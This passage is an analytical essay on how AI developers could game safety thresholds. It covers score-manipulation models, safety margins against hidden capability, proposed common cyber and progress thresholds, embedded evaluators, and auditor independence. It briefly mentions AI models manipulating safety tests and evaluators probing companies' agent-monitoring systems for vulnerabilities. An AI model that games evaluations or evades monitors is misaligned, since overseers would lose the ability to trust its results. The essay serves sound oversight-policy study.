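Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give another reason to make decisions depend less strongly on a score. In their model, a score is the sum of true quality and gaming. People game more when the decision depends more strongly on the score, and some are better at gaming than others. If everyone gamed equally, a reader could correct for it by subtracting the same amount from each score. Because they don't, a high score could reflect either true quality or skill at gaming.

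The decision-maker chooses a weight, which is how far the decision moves for each point of the score. A weight of 1 would be right if nobody gamed. In Frankel and Kartik's main example, a decision-maker who keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest data ends up at about 0.68, but the most accurate weight is about 0.59. Working out the average squared errors in that example gives:

| Weight on the score | Error from gaming that blurs the score | Error from using the score too much or too little | Total |
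|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Someone who ignores gaming and uses a weight of 1 does no better than someone who ignores the score. Moving from 0.68 to 0.59 removes only about 9 percent of the remaining error, so most of the benefit comes from accounting for gaming at all.

The lower weight works only if the decision-maker sticks to it. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, their scores are reliable enough to justify raising it to 0.74. If they expect that increase, they will game more. A developer that sets its own rules has the same difficulty keeping a promise once it knows the result.

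The advice to respond more gently to scores can reverse when the decision-maker wants to encourage the effort behind a higher score or identify the best gamers. The second exception may apply to AI, since a model's ability to manipulate a safety test is itself worth knowing about. Frankel and Kartik consider only rules in which the decision changes in proportion to the score. Their result favours gentler responses in general, but doesn't establish how many steps a safety framework should have.

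### Early warnings and safety margins

An early warning threshold adds a less expensive step, further testing, before the expensive safeguards. Suppose a score of 40 on the 100-point test triggers a fuller test, which costs the developer 8. If that test has a 5 percent chance of leading to the safeguards worth 200 to avoid, staying below 40 saves the developer an expected 18, and the developer would hide up to 3 points. If the chance is 50 percent, the expected saving is 108 and the developer would hide up to about 7. An early warning threshold is therefore harder to game when it is far enough below the dangerous level that crossing it will probably lead only to more testing.

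A safety margin puts the trigger for the most demanding commitments below the dangerous level. If the dangerous level is 50 and a test has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, a trigger at 46.7 catches 95 percent of models that are exactly at the dangerous level. The margin has to be larger to protect against developers who deliberately hide capability. If all the commitments took effect at a single step, the developer would hide up to 10 points, so the trigger would have to be at 40. If they were phased in over four steps, the developer would hide up to 5 points, and the trigger could be at 45.

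When a trigger is set below the dangerous level, developers of harmless models that fall between the two must add safeguards they don't need. Setting the margin also requires an estimate of how much a test can miss. Anthropic abandoned its sixfold buffer partly because there wasn't enough scientific basis for a precise one.

### A common floor for cyberattacks

None of these changes prevents a developer from writing an undemanding threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola and colleagues, July 2026) proposes minimum thresholds for every developer, with a shared way to measure them. Companies could set stricter ones. Shared rules would prevent developers from choosing a convenient definition, test or framework, though a mistake in those rules would affect everyone.

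For deliberate misuse, the method starts from expected harm:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

The calculation covers ten kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 such ransomware attempts a year without AI. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add 10 percent, or 5,000 attempts. At a 60 percent success rate and $4 million per success, the added harm is $12 billion a year. The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion.

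The total is then adjusted for who can use the model. The three columns use low, central and high estimates of the harm cybercrime already causes each year ($100 billion, $500 billion and $1 trillion).

| Who can use the model | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
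| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Approved customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk as a rough benchmark, although the law applies that figure to a single incident rather than a year of small ones. To get below $1 billion, safeguards would have to remove about 98.5 percent of the exposure from public access.

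Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is guesswork. The $500 billion comes from outside research, but they divided it among the ten kinds of attack so that the parts would add up to the total. They cite no source for how much harm each type of access prevents, so the low figures for approved customers are targets for an audit rather than findings. The calculation also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. A model that never succeeded in the main attack test would still score $49.9 billion, mostly from phishing and other common crimes, so the dollar total is a poor guide to whether a model has reached a new level of danger.

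The proposed threshold uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model could complete the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget and fixed software. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6, while Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 10. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview. If the proposed threshold had applied to all developers as a minimum, both models would have triggered safeguards.

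Fixing the budget and software in advance makes it harder to test a model half-heartedly or to search for a favourable setup. The statistical part of the rule is weaker. It requires the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, which is true whenever a model succeeds even once. The number of attempts also matters as much as the threshold, because a dangerous model can fail every attempt by chance. A model that completes the attack 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts and an 8 percent chance of failing all of 50.

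### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues could not find a defensible number for biological weapons, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that all three parts of the formula are hypothetical. Cybercrime, by contrast, leaves records of attempts, successes and losses, so new data can correct a bad estimate.

Existing tests also rarely cover the stages of an attack that matter most, the harder ones that involve physical work and practical skill. An attack must succeed at every stage, so its overall probability is the product of the probabilities at each stage. AI models already do very well on questions about planning, but raising the chance of good planning from 50 to 100 percent can at most double the chance of the whole attack. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation is making the harder stages easier, so they may not hold attackers back for long.

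Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to measuring the whole process. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat a twofold improvement as a warning sign. Participants did 1.82 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as well with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of that threshold. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and came without margins of error, so a score just under the threshold is weak evidence of either safety or gaming.

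According to the paper, a biology threshold would need experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each difficult stage, including how uncertain those estimates are. Nobody has yet collected such estimates in a form that all developers accept.

### A common test for the pace of AI progress

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a test with three steps:

1. Score models on an index of capability. They prefer the Epoch Capabilities Index, a version of which METR used in its study of Anthropic.
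2. Calculate the company's normal rate of improvement over a fixed past period.
3. Compare the newest model with one at least three months older. The company crosses the threshold if the improvement between them was at least five times as fast as normal.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds represent the same amount of extra progress if the "several months" in OpenAI's wording means three. Under Anthropic's threshold, a developer moves at double the normal pace for a year and gains one extra year of progress. Under OpenAI's, it moves at five times the normal pace for three months and gains four extra quarters, which is also one year.

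The paper applies the test to Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index about 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145. That is a pace of 43.6 points a year, which is 2.7 times the normal pace of 16.4 and well short of five times.

This rule is much clearer than Anthropic's, but it can miss cases that Anthropic's was meant to cover. A company that doubled its pace and kept it up for a decade would never cross a fivefold threshold. The two rules are equivalent only over a single year. This rule also applies whether or not AI caused the acceleration. Anterola and colleagues defend this by arguing that faster progress worsens other dangers whatever its cause.

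The baseline still leaves room for choice. The method is to fit a trend to a company's models, but the worked example uses a line between just two of them, with scores read from a chart. A developer could also lower its measured pace by releasing a model later. If Mythos Preview had come out after 268 days instead of 134, the measured pace would have halved. Using the date when training ended would prevent this, but outsiders often don't know that date.

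No authority could enforce any of these floors today, since California's law holds each developer only to its own framework.

### Reviewers, embedded evaluators and auditors

An outside evaluator can catch weak elicitation, undisclosed results and convenient interpretations if the developer gives it enough access and lets it publish what it finds. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring in *embedded evaluators*, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. The table compares two resulting arrangements with METR's earlier reviews. The details come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

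| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | What the developer can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR's invited reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | The report and selected internal evidence | Non-public information |
| Six METR researchers inside Anthropic | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk staff, and conversations with employees | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture |
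| Six people from Apollo Research inside OpenAI, for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion; what employees say, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Invited reviewers depend heavily on what the developer chooses to show them. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research relied substantially on non-public evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. But for a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the full text and assessed the redactions. In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where noted, no redacted information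 was important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers know how much the redactions matter without revealing the redacted information.

METR has better terms for its work inside Anthropic than for its invited reviews. Anthropic gave up its right to block publication, and METR can say whether it thinks a redaction is justified. METR's heavily redacted November study began before this arrangement, so it is a poor test of it. At OpenAI, Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But thezvi argues that the access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised.

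METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which evaluators with inside access attacked the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents for misbehaviour, and found new vulnerabilities both times. But a short test of monitoring is a narrower job than checking every judgment behind a threshold. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

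Evaluators also need a company's employees to feel free to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three people in autumn 2026, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, its staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

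### Who pays and who chooses

In all these arrangements, the developer chooses the evaluator. Anthropic will also directly fund the work of its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent, for instance by holding no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it. Accenture does not meet that condition, though it may apply only to the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access, which only METR has so far.

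METR avoids this conflict by relying on donations, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That makes it less dependent on any one developer's money, but it still needs developers to invite it back. Donations also may not cover regular audits of every company.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Under a legal requirement, a developer cannot refuse an audit or agree to one only when it expects a good result. A yearly audit can still miss a model that a company trains, uses internally and replaces between audits. A developer that can choose and pay its auditor can look for a lenient one, as banks did with rating agencies. A public body could prevent this by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a fee on all large developers. It could also assign a second auditor to some cases and compare the verdicts.

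Independence does not improve the tests themselves, so an honest auditor with a poor test may still give the public confidence in a wrong answer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results generalize much beyond the specific settings of a test.

### Arguments instead of thresholds

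Anthropic has gone furthest towards replacing thresholds with risk reports in which the developer sets out its reasoning. The argument for this is that it leaves developers no single number to aim at. A report can also cover dangers that have no threshold and use new evidence as it appears. Outsiders can examine the reasoning too. METR could find flaws in Anthropic's February argument because Anthropic had written it down. A bare statement that the model was below the threshold would have given METR less to criticise.

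Legal scholars cited by Ederer and colleagues similarly favor vague standards over precise rules, arguing that vagueness makes tax rules harder to exploit and encourages parties to a contract to respect its spirit. But a taxpayer who exploits a vague rule has to persuade a court, whereas an AI developer interprets its own standard, so vagueness can help the developer exploit it.

Anthropic's biology thresholds show the difficulty. Anterola and colleagues quote its April 2026 document on Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic acknowledged that its threshold for novel weapons, taken "at face value", described help that many models already gave. Anthropic called this a very literal reading that missed the risk it cared about, and concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. It said it would probably revise the wording, and did so in May. Its conclusion may well have been sensible, since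 a threshold that nearly every model crosses is not much use, but a developer that simply wanted to avoid a crossing would write the same thing.

Developers can game risk reports through the choice of evidence and the standard of proof, rather than through the score. A reviewer can catch this only with access to the evidence the developer left out. A numeric threshold can help if crossing it obliges the developer to write a full report and give an outside reviewer the unredacted evidence. The choice of safeguards would remain a matter of judgment. The developer could still argue that its model was safe, but it could not avoid the review. It would also have less reason to stay below the threshold, because crossing it would bring scrutiny rather than an automatic halt. Weak testing could still keep a model's score too low to trigger the review, so the outside reviewer would need the right to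 repeat the test.
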